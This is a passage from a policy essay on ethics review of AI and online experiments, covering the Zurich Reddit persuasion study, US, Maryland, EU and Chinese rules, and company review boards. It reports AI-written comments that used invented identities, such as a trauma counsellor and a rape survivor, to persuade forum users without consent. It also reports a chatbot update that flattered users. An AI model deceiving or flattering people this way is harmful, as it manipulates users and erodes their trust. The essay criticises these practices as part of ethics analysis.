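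Hurst thought pretending to be a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, but she admitted she might not have foreseen it. Giving the committee power to bind the researchers would not by itself have solved this problem, because the plan the committee saw did not include the comments the model would write. A committee reviewing a language model needs sample outputs, or firm limits such as a ban on invented biographies.

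Nothing in these accounts suggests American federal funding, so the Common Rule probably did not apply. But by its definitions, the project was research and the people who received replies were its subjects. Whether the risk was minimal depends on the reply. People on r/changemyview ask strangers to contradict them, so a generic argument about teachers' pay would add little to the risks they ordinarily face. An invented account of rape could distress a reader who had survived rape and had not agreed to take part in a study.

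### Moderators, Reddit and the university

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's members on April 26. The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They demanded an apology and asked the university to prevent publication, partly because a published paper would encourage others to run similar experiments.

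The chair of the ethics committee answered that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the committee would coordinate with online communities before future studies of this kind. But the university also said that the risks were minimal and the insights important, so suppressing the paper would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who wrote that manipulating people through deception and without consent is "not 'low risk'" and had caused harm here. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations.

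Reddit reacted more forcefully. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers would not publish the results and that it was investigating. The researchers at first defended breaking the forum's rules because the topic was so important, but later apologised. Public anger and Reddit's lawyers kept the paper out of a journal, but only after the forum's members had been deceived for four months.

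The researchers had argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, but other studies weaken that defence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, approved by an Oxford ethics committee, in which people consented to take part but were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also had ethics approval and every participant's consent. Researchers can therefore ask for consent without revealing the fact that matters most to the result.

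Consent doesn't entirely remove the Zurich researchers' difficulty. People in those experiments knew somebody was studying them, and they may have argued differently than they would at home. A forum could agree to a test in advance without its members knowing the dates, but some communities, including this one, would refuse. Hurst's question about the value of the knowledge then matters, and a slightly more realistic estimate of AI persuasion seems a weak reason to override a refusal.

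Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemned the experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they did not want outside researchers to stop experimenting. They recognised a real danger in the backlash. If universities avoid the subject, the companies that sell language models will know far more than anyone else about how persuasive their products are.

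### Delay, cost and conflicting decisions

Three critics have made the broader case against review boards. Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that boards do more harm than good. He says research is not especially dangerous, and that boards make unpredictable decisions with few of the constraints courts work under, such as precedent and appeal. Zachary Schrag's history *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) describes how officials extended rules designed for medical research to interviews, surveys and other social science, with little evidence that this work caused comparable harm. Simon Whitney, a doctor, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that excessive review delays lifesaving treatments, though he wants to repair the system.

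The units in the Michigan programme recorded about 19,500 catheter-days a month. At the average infection rates before and after the programme, that works out at about 150 infections a month at the start and 27 at the end. If review had delayed the whole programme by three months, about 370 more infections would have followed. This estimate is rough because it applies the average rate to every unit and credits the programme with the entire fall, but it shows that waiting isn't automatically safe. Delaying a chatbot update that corrects dangerous medical advice could also harm users, though they would lose very little by waiting for an update that only makes the chatbot more charming.

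Green, Lowery and colleagues measured both delay and inconsistency in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). They submitted one observational study, which did not change anybody's treatment, to the boards of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study, although it did not qualify; 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, which is more than two years of work for one person at 40 hours a week.

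Some variation is reasonable, because a local board may know something about its patients that others don't. But local knowledge can hardly explain why one board thought this study needed no review and another thought it too dangerous to allow. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found similar inconsistency across studies of American boards, which differed in how they applied the regulations, how long they took and what they decided.

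Inconsistency can also make review too lenient if researchers can choose their board. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, once made up a medical device and sent a plan for testing it to three independent boards, which are not part of the institutions whose research they review. One approved the plan and later closed, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Independent boards reviewed 48 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. AI companies would probably use them too, as OpenAI and MIT did for their chatbot trial. A board that depends on fees has a reason to please its customers, especially companies that test products every week.

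### Counting forms instead of harm

The federal government inspects few review boards each year. GAO reports that OHRP and the FDA oversee about 2,300 boards, and that OHRP has inspected fewer than 1 percent of those under its authority each year since 2010. OHRP had three or four employees working on compliance. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year.

When FDA inspectors found problems serious enough for a warning or restrictions, the most common ones were inadequate meeting minutes and missing written procedures. Critics see this as proof that the system rewards paperwork. They are partly right, but without minutes nobody can tell whether a board discussed a risk. OHRP's inspections also found more substantial faults, such as consent forms that did not explain the risks properly and boards that approved studies without enough information.

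Neither agency has assessed how well review protects people, although GAO found that official bodies had been recommending such an assessment since 1998. Measuring this is difficult because a board is only one safeguard among several. If nobody is harmed in a trial, the reason might be the board, a careful doctor or good luck. Counting reported injuries isn't a fair measure either, because a board that reviews cancer trials will have more of them than one that reviews questionnaires. When HHS considered a central database of such events, many commenters doubted that it would give valid comparisons.

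GAO asked HHS to bring experts together to look for better ways to measure effectiveness. HHS held the discussions but did not adopt a new method, and GAO has marked the recommendation as carried out. By December 2025, HHS was reporting that staff cuts had slowed its work on GAO's other recommendations.

One option GAO describes is to give boards invented research plans and see whether they notice the ethical problems. This would also work for AI, where a mock plan could describe a chatbot test that recorded only how much users liked each version and how often they returned, as OpenAI's test did in April 2025. If most boards failed to ask how the company would detect harm, that would be good evidence against putting them in charge of such tests.

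### Harm that falls outside the review

The Zurich experiment may have harmed people who never received an AI reply. Members of r/changemyview now have more reason to wonder whether a stranger's painful story is real. Sarah Gilbert, one of the researchers who later argued for transparent experiments, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people stopped trusting that they were talking to humans. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, argues that rules based on individual consent can miss harm to a community and its norms. It suggests consulting communities and prohibiting false identities in debate forums.

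The Common Rule is poorly suited to this kind of harm because it focuses on risks to individual subjects, and under it review boards are not supposed to consider later uses of a study's findings.

Boards have good reason to leave those uses aside. They have no special ability to predict politics, and if they could reject a study because its findings might do harm, they could also block research whose conclusions they disliked. Anyone who shares Schneider's and Schrag's worries about censorship should want to keep that limit. People who are mainly concerned about powerful AI want somebody to consider the wider consequences, but a five-person committee that approves questionnaires seems poorly suited to do so.

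### What review prevents without a record

Defenders of review boards reply that much of the benefit doesn't appear in the boards' records, because researchers who know a board will read their plans drop their worst ideas before submitting them. Suppose that, without review, 10 of every 1,000 planned studies would seriously harm someone. Researchers abandon eight of these because they expect review, the board stops one, and it misses one. An auditor reading the board's files would find 992 plans, including one harmful study that the board stopped and one that it missed. The board would look almost useless, even though review had prevented nine of the 10 harmful studies.

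However, the files would look the same if nobody had ever planned the other eight. It is plausible that review deters researchers, but a defender can't assume that it deters many, and professional reputation, journals and the fear of lawsuits deter people too. The Zurich experiment illustrates the limits of deterrence. The researchers knew that a committee would see their plan and submitted it anyway, perhaps because they also knew that the committee's advice would not bind them.

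Critics of review have a similar problem with their own evidence. Researchers can easily count the days and hours that review takes and the contradictory decisions that boards make, but the harm that review prevents is harder to see. The figures from the veterans' clinics show that review can be slow and arbitrary, without showing how many people would be hurt if there were none.

Some of the worst faults can also be fixed. Since 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies at several American institutions to use a single board, which would have spared the Michigan hospitals having to seek approval one by one. The rule's 2018 revision exempted more low-risk research. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. A group of researchers and board leaders formed in 2018 is trying to develop measures of how effective boards are, and the University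 of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* cites GAO's findings as a reason for that work.

These repairs would not answer Schneider's objection, because even a faster and more consistent board may do more harm than it prevents. Nobody has the data to settle that for research as a whole, but it is easier to judge for particular kinds of study. Review could do little for patients whose doctors were washing their hands. In Zurich, a binding decision could have stopped the Reddit experiment or at least forced the researchers to ask the forum first.

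## Laws that require consent or review for tests on users

The Zurich committee could only advise the researchers, but lawmakers elsewhere have tried to set binding rules for private companies as well as universities. Maryland has applied the federal research rules to privately funded work since 2002. US senators have three times introduced a bill requiring consent for experiments on users of very large online services. The European Union has rules for testing high-risk AI systems on the public, and China requires many organisations that develop AI to arrange ethics reviews. But for different reasons, most of these rules would not cover a chatbot company that runs A/B tests and trains its model on live users.

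### Maryland's law on privately funded research

Maryland passed House Bill 917 in 2002, after parents sued an institute over its study of children and lead paint. The parents complained that researchers had not warned them about lead exposure or properly explained the risks. CNS Maryland's *Child Research Not Threatened by Court Ruling, Groups Assure Maryland Legislature* (2001) reports that Jack Schwartz, an assistant attorney general, then advised legislators to consider covering research groups with no federal ties. The law took effect on October 1, 2002.

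The main provision of Maryland's law, § 13-2002, prohibits research on a human subject unless it follows the federal regulations. This applies to "all research using a human subject", even where the regulations limit their own scope. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025) reproduces the statute for the university's investigators, and Counsel Stack's *Maryland Statutes § 13-2002* has the same wording for 2026.

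Maryland removed the funding requirement but kept the rest of the federal system. The statute uses the federal definitions of "research" and "human subject", so a company can still argue that its test was not designed to produce generalizable knowledge. It also adopts "any subsequent revision" of the regulations. If HHS widens the exemptions, as it is considering, Maryland's law will cover less research without a state vote.

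In a letter to the governor approving the bill, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) said the federal exemptions would still apply. But researchers need a reasonable process for deciding whether a study is exempt, and the letter quotes federal advice that investigators should not decide this alone. Rob Morris more or less decided it alone when he said Koko's test of GPT-3 would have been exempt at a university.

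The attorney general enforces the statute and can ask a court to stop unlawful research. The attorney general may not duplicate a federal agency's enforcement, or sue if a federal agency has determined that an investigation is not warranted. It is unclear whether the second limit applies when a federal agency rejects a complaint only because it has no authority over a private company.

Maryland also lets any person request the minutes of a review board's meetings. The board must provide them within 30 days, after removing confidential material.

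### The 2014 letter to the attorney general

Grimmelmann used the provision on minutes to find out whether Facebook and OkCupid had review boards. Facebook refused his request and OkCupid didn't reply. He concluded that neither had one, according to the Associated Press' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*.

In September 2014, Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to Maryland's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, arguing that Facebook's emotion experiment and OkCupid's false match scores had broken the 2002 law. MediaPost reported that they wanted Gansler to seek a court order forbidding further experiments on users without informed consent. Grimmelmann made the accusation publicly in a blog post, *Facebook and OkCupid's Experiments Were Illegal* (2014).

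Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland's law applied to "research conducted under these circumstances". Grimmelmann thought the company had weakened its own case because one of its lawyers had repeatedly called the work "research" in a letter to him. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* answered that calling work "research" doesn't bring it within the legal definition. Techdirt argued that "generalizable knowledge" refers to studies meant to add to public knowledge, while Facebook and OkCupid were trying to improve their services.

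Techdirt also argued that Grimmelmann's interpretation would lead to absurd results, because companies might need a review board to test headlines, survey a film's audience or ask people whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi. The last two examples are weak, because Maryland kept the federal exemptions, which cover taste tests and most anonymous surveys of adults. The headline test is a better example, because readers would not have agreed to take part, so the test would be hard to exempt if it counted as research. But a publisher that only wants to know which headline suits one article has a good argument that it isn't doing research.

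Techdirt's argument fits OkCupid better than Facebook, whose paper reported a general finding about how emotions spread.

Gansler told the Associated Press that his office would review the allegations and wanted to meet the companies to ask whether they had given users enough notice and whether they planned to do anything similar again. He noted that they had already stopped. There is no public sign that he or any later attorney general went to court over either experiment, or has ever enforced the law against a technology company.

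### A chatbot company in Maryland

The statute would probably not have required review of the A/B test that OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update, because the test was close to pure product testing. It is more likely to have required review of OpenAI's analysis of emotional reliance in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, because that analysis sought general findings. If the researchers could readily identify the users, they would have needed a board's approval or a proper decision that the study was exempt.

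Whether online learning counts as research depends on how broadly an official or judge reads the definition. If they accepted SACHRP's comparison with diagnostic tests, continuous training such as Cursor's would be research, and Maryland's law would apply to it even without federal funding.

Maryland's law would also make it harder to avoid review by dividing a study between a company and a university. The companies' part of the Cornell and Stony Brook studies went unreviewed under the federal rule, but in Maryland that part would need review if it was research.

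A company in another state might still argue that it does no research in Maryland. The Maryland Attorney General describes the law as covering research "conducted in Maryland", and an engineer in San Francisco can run an A/B test on people in Baltimore. Grimmelmann and Henry assumed that the law applies if the participants are in Maryland. No court appears to have settled the question.

Maryland has therefore done much of what Grimmelmann wanted other lawmakers to do. Its law also gives companies a reason to keep their findings private, as critics of his proposal would predict.

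### The DETOUR bill's rule on experiments

A bill in the US Congress avoided this problem by leaving out the phrase "generalizable knowledge". Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019), or DETOUR Act, in April of that year. It mainly targeted manipulative design, such as screens that trick people into handing over data, but it also prohibited dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments "except with the informed consent of each user involved". Agreeing to a company's general terms would not count as consent.

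The bill covered companies with more than 100 million authenticated users (people who log in) in any 30-day period. That would have included Facebook and very probably OpenAI, but not Koko, which had a little over 2 million users.

Warner and Fischer reintroduced the bill in December 2021 and July 2023, with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as co-sponsors. LegiList's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* describes a House version from the Congress that ended in January 2021, and another was before a House committee in December 2021 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). The table compares the three Senate versions.

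| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Studies of users' observable actions and of mental states inferred from them | Almost the same | Only research with interventions designed to alter users' emotions |
| People who cannot consent for themselves | Children under 13 | Children under 13 | Anyone under 17 |
| What users must hear at least every 90 days | Which engagement or sales experiments included them | The general purpose of any research using their data | The general purpose of covered research using their data |
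| Data collected without proper consent | No specific rule | Delete it or stop the research | Delete it or stop the research |
| Right to opt out later | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Fate | Did not become law | Died in committee | Did not become law |

LegiScan's *DETOUR Act* (2021) shows that the second version did not get past the Senate commerce committee, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists the third version as defunct. It is unclear whether anyone has introduced a successor since 2025.

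The 2021 version of the bill would have required consent for OpenAI's A/B test because the company divided users into groups and studied what they did, including whether they returned. The requirement would have applied whether or not the company wanted to learn anything general. The Common Rule lets a review board waive consent for minimal-risk work, but the bill did not, so a large company would have faced a stricter consent rule than a university.

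The sponsors tried to protect trivial tests, but the protection fit the consent rule poorly. Under the U.S. Senate's 2021 text, an industry standards body would write guidance on harmless conduct, such as small changes to styles, layouts or text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not act against a company that relied on this guidance in good faith. But the guidance was supposed to identify changes that don't impair users' choices or make children use a product compulsively. The consent rule applied to dividing users into groups, so a cautious lawyer might have doubted that the guidance covered the test itself.

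The U.S. Senate's much narrower 2023 version solved this by requiring consent only for research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". That wording fits Facebook's experiment very well but the April update badly, because OpenAI could say that it was looking for the version people preferred and had no plan to change their moods. Flattery can change someone's mood whether or not the company designed it to. A company could also avoid the rule by not thinking carefully about a test's emotional effects.

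The consent rule would not have applied to online learning in any version, as long as the company gave everyone the same model and didn't divide users into groups. The earlier versions might still have required a review board to approve it, because they covered any behavioural research based on users' activity.

### Boards chosen by the company

All three versions required large companies to set up an "independent review board" with power to approve, change or reject their behavioural research. Each company would choose its own board and would have to give the FTC the members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest, along with an account of how the board reported to management. The FTC would also write rules to protect the board from improper influence.

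The veto covered only research, so a company could still have launched a version like OpenAI's flattering update as an ordinary product release.

The requirement to disclose experiments may have been the bill's most useful part. Companies would have had to tell the public, at least every 90 days, about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. A company running 300 such tests a year would have listed about 74 each time. Journalists and researchers would have read the list, even if few users did. The first two versions required disclosure even if a company never published its results. In 2023, the sponsors narrowed this duty too, so that it covered only research on emotions.

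The bill's rule on deleting data would have been difficult to apply to AI. A company that found it lacked consent would have had two business days to get it. Otherwise, the company would have had to delete the data or, if it couldn't, end the research. The bill did not specify what should happen to a model that had already learned from the data.

The American Action Forum objected in *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* that the bill "massively extends" the commission's authority over large online companies. That fairly describes the 2019 version, which covered nearly any study of what users do. The objection is weaker against the 2023 consent rule, which would have been too narrow to cover many of the tests chatbot companies run.

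### Testing high-risk AI in the European Union

Unlike the DETOUR bill, the EU's AI Act is in force. Its *Article 60* lets companies test high-risk AI systems on people "in real world conditions" before the systems are on the market. It applies outside regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled test programmes that a public authority supervises. Article 60 is partly a privilege, because a company that meets its conditions can test a system that doesn't yet satisfy all the Act's requirements for sale.

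A system that could hurt someone is legally "high-risk" only if it belongs to one of two groups. The first, in the Act's Annex III, covers particular uses in fields such as employment, education, credit, policing and border control, including software that ranks job applicants. The second is certain products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Suppose a company adapts its chatbot to grade school exams and wants to test it on pupils before selling it. It would have to send a plan covering the test's aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out automatic approval. The company would also have to register the test in an EU database and get an identification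 number. Tests of police and migration systems are registered in a section that the public can't see.

The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The company must report any serious incident, and it must fix the problem at once or else suspend or end the test. Authorities can inspect without warning, and the company is liable under existing law for any damage the test causes.

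People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This requirement makes sense for an exam grade, because a teacher can mark the paper again. It would be much harder to meet for a chatbot that comforts people in distress, because nobody can undo the effect of a reply once someone has read it.

### Consent under Article 61

Participants must consent before the test starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces Article 61, which lists what the company has to explain:

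- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions and how long the person will take part
- the right to refuse, or to leave at any time without giving a reason
- how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's identification number and a contact for questions

The company must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. A participant who leaves the test can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but leaving doesn't affect what the company has already done. The Act has no general waiver for minimal-risk tests. The only exception is for law enforcement tests that would be impossible if the police had to ask for consent. Those tests must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete their data afterwards.

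The Act's explanatory recitals distinguish consent to take part in a test from consent to the use of personal data under privacy law. A setting that controls whether a chatbot trains on a user's conversations covers at most the second, so a company could not rely on it to enrol users in an Article 60 test. Article 60 also leaves in place any ethics review that EU or national law requires, so approval from the market regulator does not replace approval from a research ethics committee.

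### Why most chatbot tests fall outside Article 60

OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 would not have needed approval under Article 60, even if the article had already applied. A general-purpose chatbot normally isn't high-risk, because that classification depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it. Asking ChatGPT which job applicant to hire doesn't make it a recruitment system. The same model would normally be high-risk if a company sold it to employers for ranking applicants.

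Article 60 would exclude most tests, even of high-risk systems, because it covers tests "at any time before the placing on the market", and companies run most A/B tests on products people already use. The Act also defines real-world testing as temporary testing to gather data and check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, whereas OpenAI wanted to know which version people liked.

Online learning fits the procedure even less well. Cursor's model could complete 144 five-hour update cycles in the 30 days an authority has to consider a plan. One plan might cover the whole updating process, but only before the product goes on sale and for no more than a year in total. An online learning system usually needs paying customers and has no planned end date.

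### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act to extend Article 60 beyond the uses in Annex III to AI in products under several EU safety laws, including those on medical devices. If a company sold a therapy chatbot as a medical device and the chatbot counted as high-risk, Article 60 could now apply to a trial before its release. The rules on testing medical devices would still apply.

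The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets each member state create a testing scheme for AI in a further group of products, such as cars and aircraft. States that do so must require an agreed plan and keep most of Article 60's safeguards, including informed consent.

The Omnibus let companies test more kinds of system before release. It did not change Article 61 or extend Article 60 to products already on sale, and it added no duty to get consent for an A/B test of an ordinary chatbot.

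Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions for providers* records that Article 60 began to apply on August 2, 2026. But the main obligations for the high-risk systems in Annex III were postponed from that day to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, a company has less reason to use the testing procedure, because it may be able to put the exam-grading system straight on the market without the approval, registration and consent that a trial would require.

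### China's ethics committees

Chinese regulators first consider the kind of technology an organisation is developing. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, dates China's general rules to September 2023. Institutions working on AI, medicine or the life sciences had to set up an ethics committee if their research was "ethically sensitive", according to Asia News Network's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. The committee had to check approved projects at least once a year.

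In spring 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government bodies issued a separate set of measures for AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* translates an earlier draft, which required companies, universities and other developers to set up an ethics committee or pay an outside one. The final version still allows them to use an outside committee, which helps small companies. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that reviews should focus on human well-being, fairness, and whether people can control and trust the system. Reviews also cover how developers choose training data.

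A second review by outside experts is necessary for three kinds of development, which an official explanation in China Electronics News lists:

1. Systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
2. Models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes.
3. Highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

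The organisation's own committee, or the outside service it uses, does the first review. A local authority or ministry then appoints experts, who must respond within 30 days. The committee makes the final decision based on their opinion and normally checks the project again at least every six months. If the ethical risks change substantially, the whole process starts again.

A popular chatbot could easily fall into the second category, since millions of people ask it about news and politics. A companion chatbot might fall into the first because it can strongly affect people's emotions, although the Chinese phrase for "systems combining humans and machines" may refer to something more physical, such as a brain implant. A coding assistant like Cursor's seems to fit none of the three categories, though it could still need an ordinary committee review.

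China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* describes an exemption from expert review in the 2023 draft. It covers listed activities that the state already regulates by other means, such as administrative approval. If officials apply a similar exemption broadly, the most widely used chatbots could go without expert review because they already face other checks.

### Ethics review and political control

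Chinese committees have a wider task than American ones. CSET summarises the aim of the draft AI measures as confirming that technology does not endanger human life or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Critics of AI who want American boards to consider the wider effects of research might welcome such a mandate. Opponents fear it because a committee that can block a chatbot for manipulating public opinion can also block an honest one to protect the government.

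The committee may also lack independence. It belongs to the company whose work it reviews, and where experts are involved, the government appoints them. Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone will speak for users when the company and the government want the same thing.

Little is publicly known about how the committees work in practice. In May 2026, the ministry started a pilot programme in provinces that already host national AI zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The report lists emotional dependence among the risks that made the programme necessary, so officials are at least aware of the danger in companion chatbots. The AI measures are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether committees will reject or change many projects.

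### Triggers and gaps

The four approaches differ mainly in the fact that triggers a legal duty. Each trigger leaves out some tests that could seriously harm users.

| Law or bill | Main trigger | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland's 2002 statute | The purpose of producing generalizable knowledge, whoever pays | Dangerous tests meant only to improve a product |
| DETOUR bill, 2019 and 2021 | Behavioural research by a company with more than 100 million users | Smaller services such as Koko |
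| DETOUR bill, 2023 | An intervention designed to alter emotions, at a company of the same size | Smaller services, and emotional harm that the company did not intend |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | A high-risk system that is not yet on the market | Ordinary chatbots, and tests after release |
| China's ethics measures | Ethically sensitive research, with expert review for listed types of system | Risky tests of systems that officials do not consider sensitive |

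The size threshold in the DETOUR bill is easier to check than a company's purpose, and it covers the companies whose mistakes affect the most people. But it does not protect users of a small mental health service, who may each face a much greater risk. The EU's categories work well when a system has one clear purpose, such as grading exams. They are harder to apply to a general chatbot, which one person may use as a tutor, a therapist and a search engine on the same day.

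If all these rules had applied to OpenAI in April 2025, only the first two versions of the DETOUR bill would clearly have required users' consent to the A/B test. They would also have required consent to a test of button colours, because they did not distinguish tests by risk. China's rules might have required a review of the model, but a reviewer who approved ChatGPT as a type of system might not have seen the version that flattered people.

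China's rule on substantial changes in risk comes closest to dealing with online learning, because it applies to systems that reviewers have already approved. But it works only if somebody notices the change, as Cursor's engineers did when their model began asking too many questions. A company that measured only users' approval and return visits could let a chatbot become more dangerous without seeing any reason to request a new review.

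## Alternatives to an IRB: company boards, funding conditions and pre-approved changes

Few laws require chatbot companies to submit their tests for review, so any review may have to take a different form from an IRB's. Facebook set up an internal review process after the emotion experiment, and the law professor Ryan Calo had already proposed something similar for every company that studies its customers on a large scale. Stanford University withholds some research grants until applicants have addressed the harm their work could do to society. The FDA lets makers of medical AI get planned changes approved in advance.

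| | Who decides | What they review | When | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's process | A research lead, or five employees for sensitive work | Research proposals | Before the research starts | The research does not begin |
| Calo's consumer boards (proposed) | A small committee of employees | Studies of consumers | Before a new project goes ahead | Left to each company's rules |
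| Stanford's review | A faculty panel advises and the funding programme decides | Risks to society | After the merit review, before the money arrives | The programme can withhold the grant |
| The FDA's change plans | The FDA | Future changes to a medical device, and how the maker will test them | When the maker applies to sell the device | Each significant change needs its own application |

### Facebook's review after 2014

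In October 2014, Facebook announced an enhanced review for research on particular groups of people or on deeply personal matters such as emotions. Projects with academic partners would also get further review. The emotion experiment would have qualified for both reviews, because it studied emotions and had academic partners.

*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how the process worked two years later. An employee proposes a study to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve a standard product test, such as a comparison of button sizes, but sends a sensitive study to a group of five experts. They can consult outsiders, and the study begins only if all five agree that its benefits are clear and that the researchers have dealt with the possible downsides.

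That is stricter than an IRB in one respect, because an IRB needs only a majority. But according to Jackman, the group considers benefits to Facebook, which an IRB would not. Jackman's description of what the group weighs doesn't mention consent. All five members are employees, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, and the Benton Institute reported that Facebook would not name them.

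The process also depends heavily on whoever decides which studies are sensitive. MIT Technology Review reported that senior managers made that choice, and gave Facebook's suicide prevention programme as an example of work that needed review by the full group. A manager would easily recognise that programme as sensitive. OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 would have been harder to recognise because it looked like a routine comparison of several product versions. Some of the users were vulnerable, though nobody had set out to study vulnerable people.

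Still, an internal process can cover far more studies than an outside board could. Jackman wrote that all research proposed at Facebook went through its internal process, and that research leads would rather refer too many studies to the review group than too few. The post gives no figures for how many studies the group changed or refused, so it is hard to tell how strict the review was.

### Meta's experiment on suspected scrapers

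The 2025 Meta paper *Predictive Response Optimization* shows how company reviewers reasoned about one experiment. Its system, PRO, responds to accounts that appear to be scraping, or using software to copy other people's information in bulk. Its responses include showing a warning, demanding a code sent by text message, logging the account out and temporarily disabling it. PRO predicts how each response would affect the amount of scraping, the number of days the account stays active and the number of days its owner reports a bug. It picks the response with the best predicted total across these measures, while sometimes trying the others. Meta retrained PRO daily.

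In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned about 2.08 million flagged accounts on Instagram and Facebook to either PRO or the companies' existing rules. PRO reduced scraping by 59 percent on Instagram and by 4.5 percent on Facebook, where the existing rules were more sophisticated. Bug reports rose on Instagram and fell on Facebook, but both changes could have been due to chance.

The flagging software was correct about 90 percent of the time. If a tenth of the accounts were flagged by mistake, PRO was choosing responses for about 104,000 accounts whose owners had not been scraping. Those owners weren't necessarily worse off for being in the experiment, because Instagram's old rules disabled any account with a high enough score, while PRO had gentler options.

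The researchers used the Common Rule's criteria for approving a study as a guide. On consent, they argued that they couldn't know in advance whom the software would flag, and that people who knew about a security study might behave differently or decline to join. They therefore relied on "proxy consent", in which an institution agrees on behalf of its users, as a university might when researchers measure traffic on its network. Meta's reviewers noted that every user had accepted terms of service that covered the use of data to investigate suspicious activity, and concluded that these terms were transparent enough.

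This reasoning is weak. A university has some reason to refuse outsiders who want to study its network, but here Meta was consenting on its users' behalf to its own experiment. Permission to investigate suspicious activity also doesn't cover assigning penalties at random. The conclusion may still have been right, because researchers can't sensibly ask scrapers for consent to be blocked, and an IRB might well have waived the requirement. But an IRB could have asked what happened to people flagged by mistake and whether Meta told them afterwards. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had rigorously tested their assumptions about how asking for consent would bias such a study.

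They also called their selection of subjects equitable because a random number generator did it, but the generator only decided which system handled each account. The flagging software had chosen the accounts, and it may make more mistakes about some kinds of people than others. The paper identifies one group at risk, "power users" whose harmless activity looks automated. They are so few that wrongly penalising them hardly affects the averages PRO is supposed to protect.

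PRO corrected one harm without a committee. A bug in an identity check left some people unable to get back into their accounts, and their activity fell. That drop changed PRO's predictions when Meta retrained it, and two days after the bug came to light, PRO had stopped using the check. This worked because PRO measured activity. When Meta noticed signs that PRO was treating people on Instagram's mobile website too harshly, engineers had to add a new metric before the treatment became less harsh.

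### Calo's consumer subject review boards

Calo made his proposal in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), a year before the Facebook experiment became public. He worried that companies know far more about their customers than customers know about them, and usually control the setting in which the two meet. A marketer might use data to learn when someone trying to give up junk food has the least willpower, and advertise to them then.

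Calo wanted the government or industry to commission a counterpart to the *Belmont Report* for research on consumers. Each company that did such research at scale would then set up a small committee of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering, working under rules fixed in advance. The committee could fast-track projects clearly meant to benefit customers. It would look harder at projects such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding a refund.

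He did not want companies to follow the full IRB rules, because they have to work quickly, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. A company that set up a board might avoid some scandals, and the FTC might protect it from enforcement (a "safe harbor") if the board was robust and transparent enough. After the Facebook controversy, Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* quoted his view that Facebook would have fared better with established criteria and a record of when and why it had approved the study.

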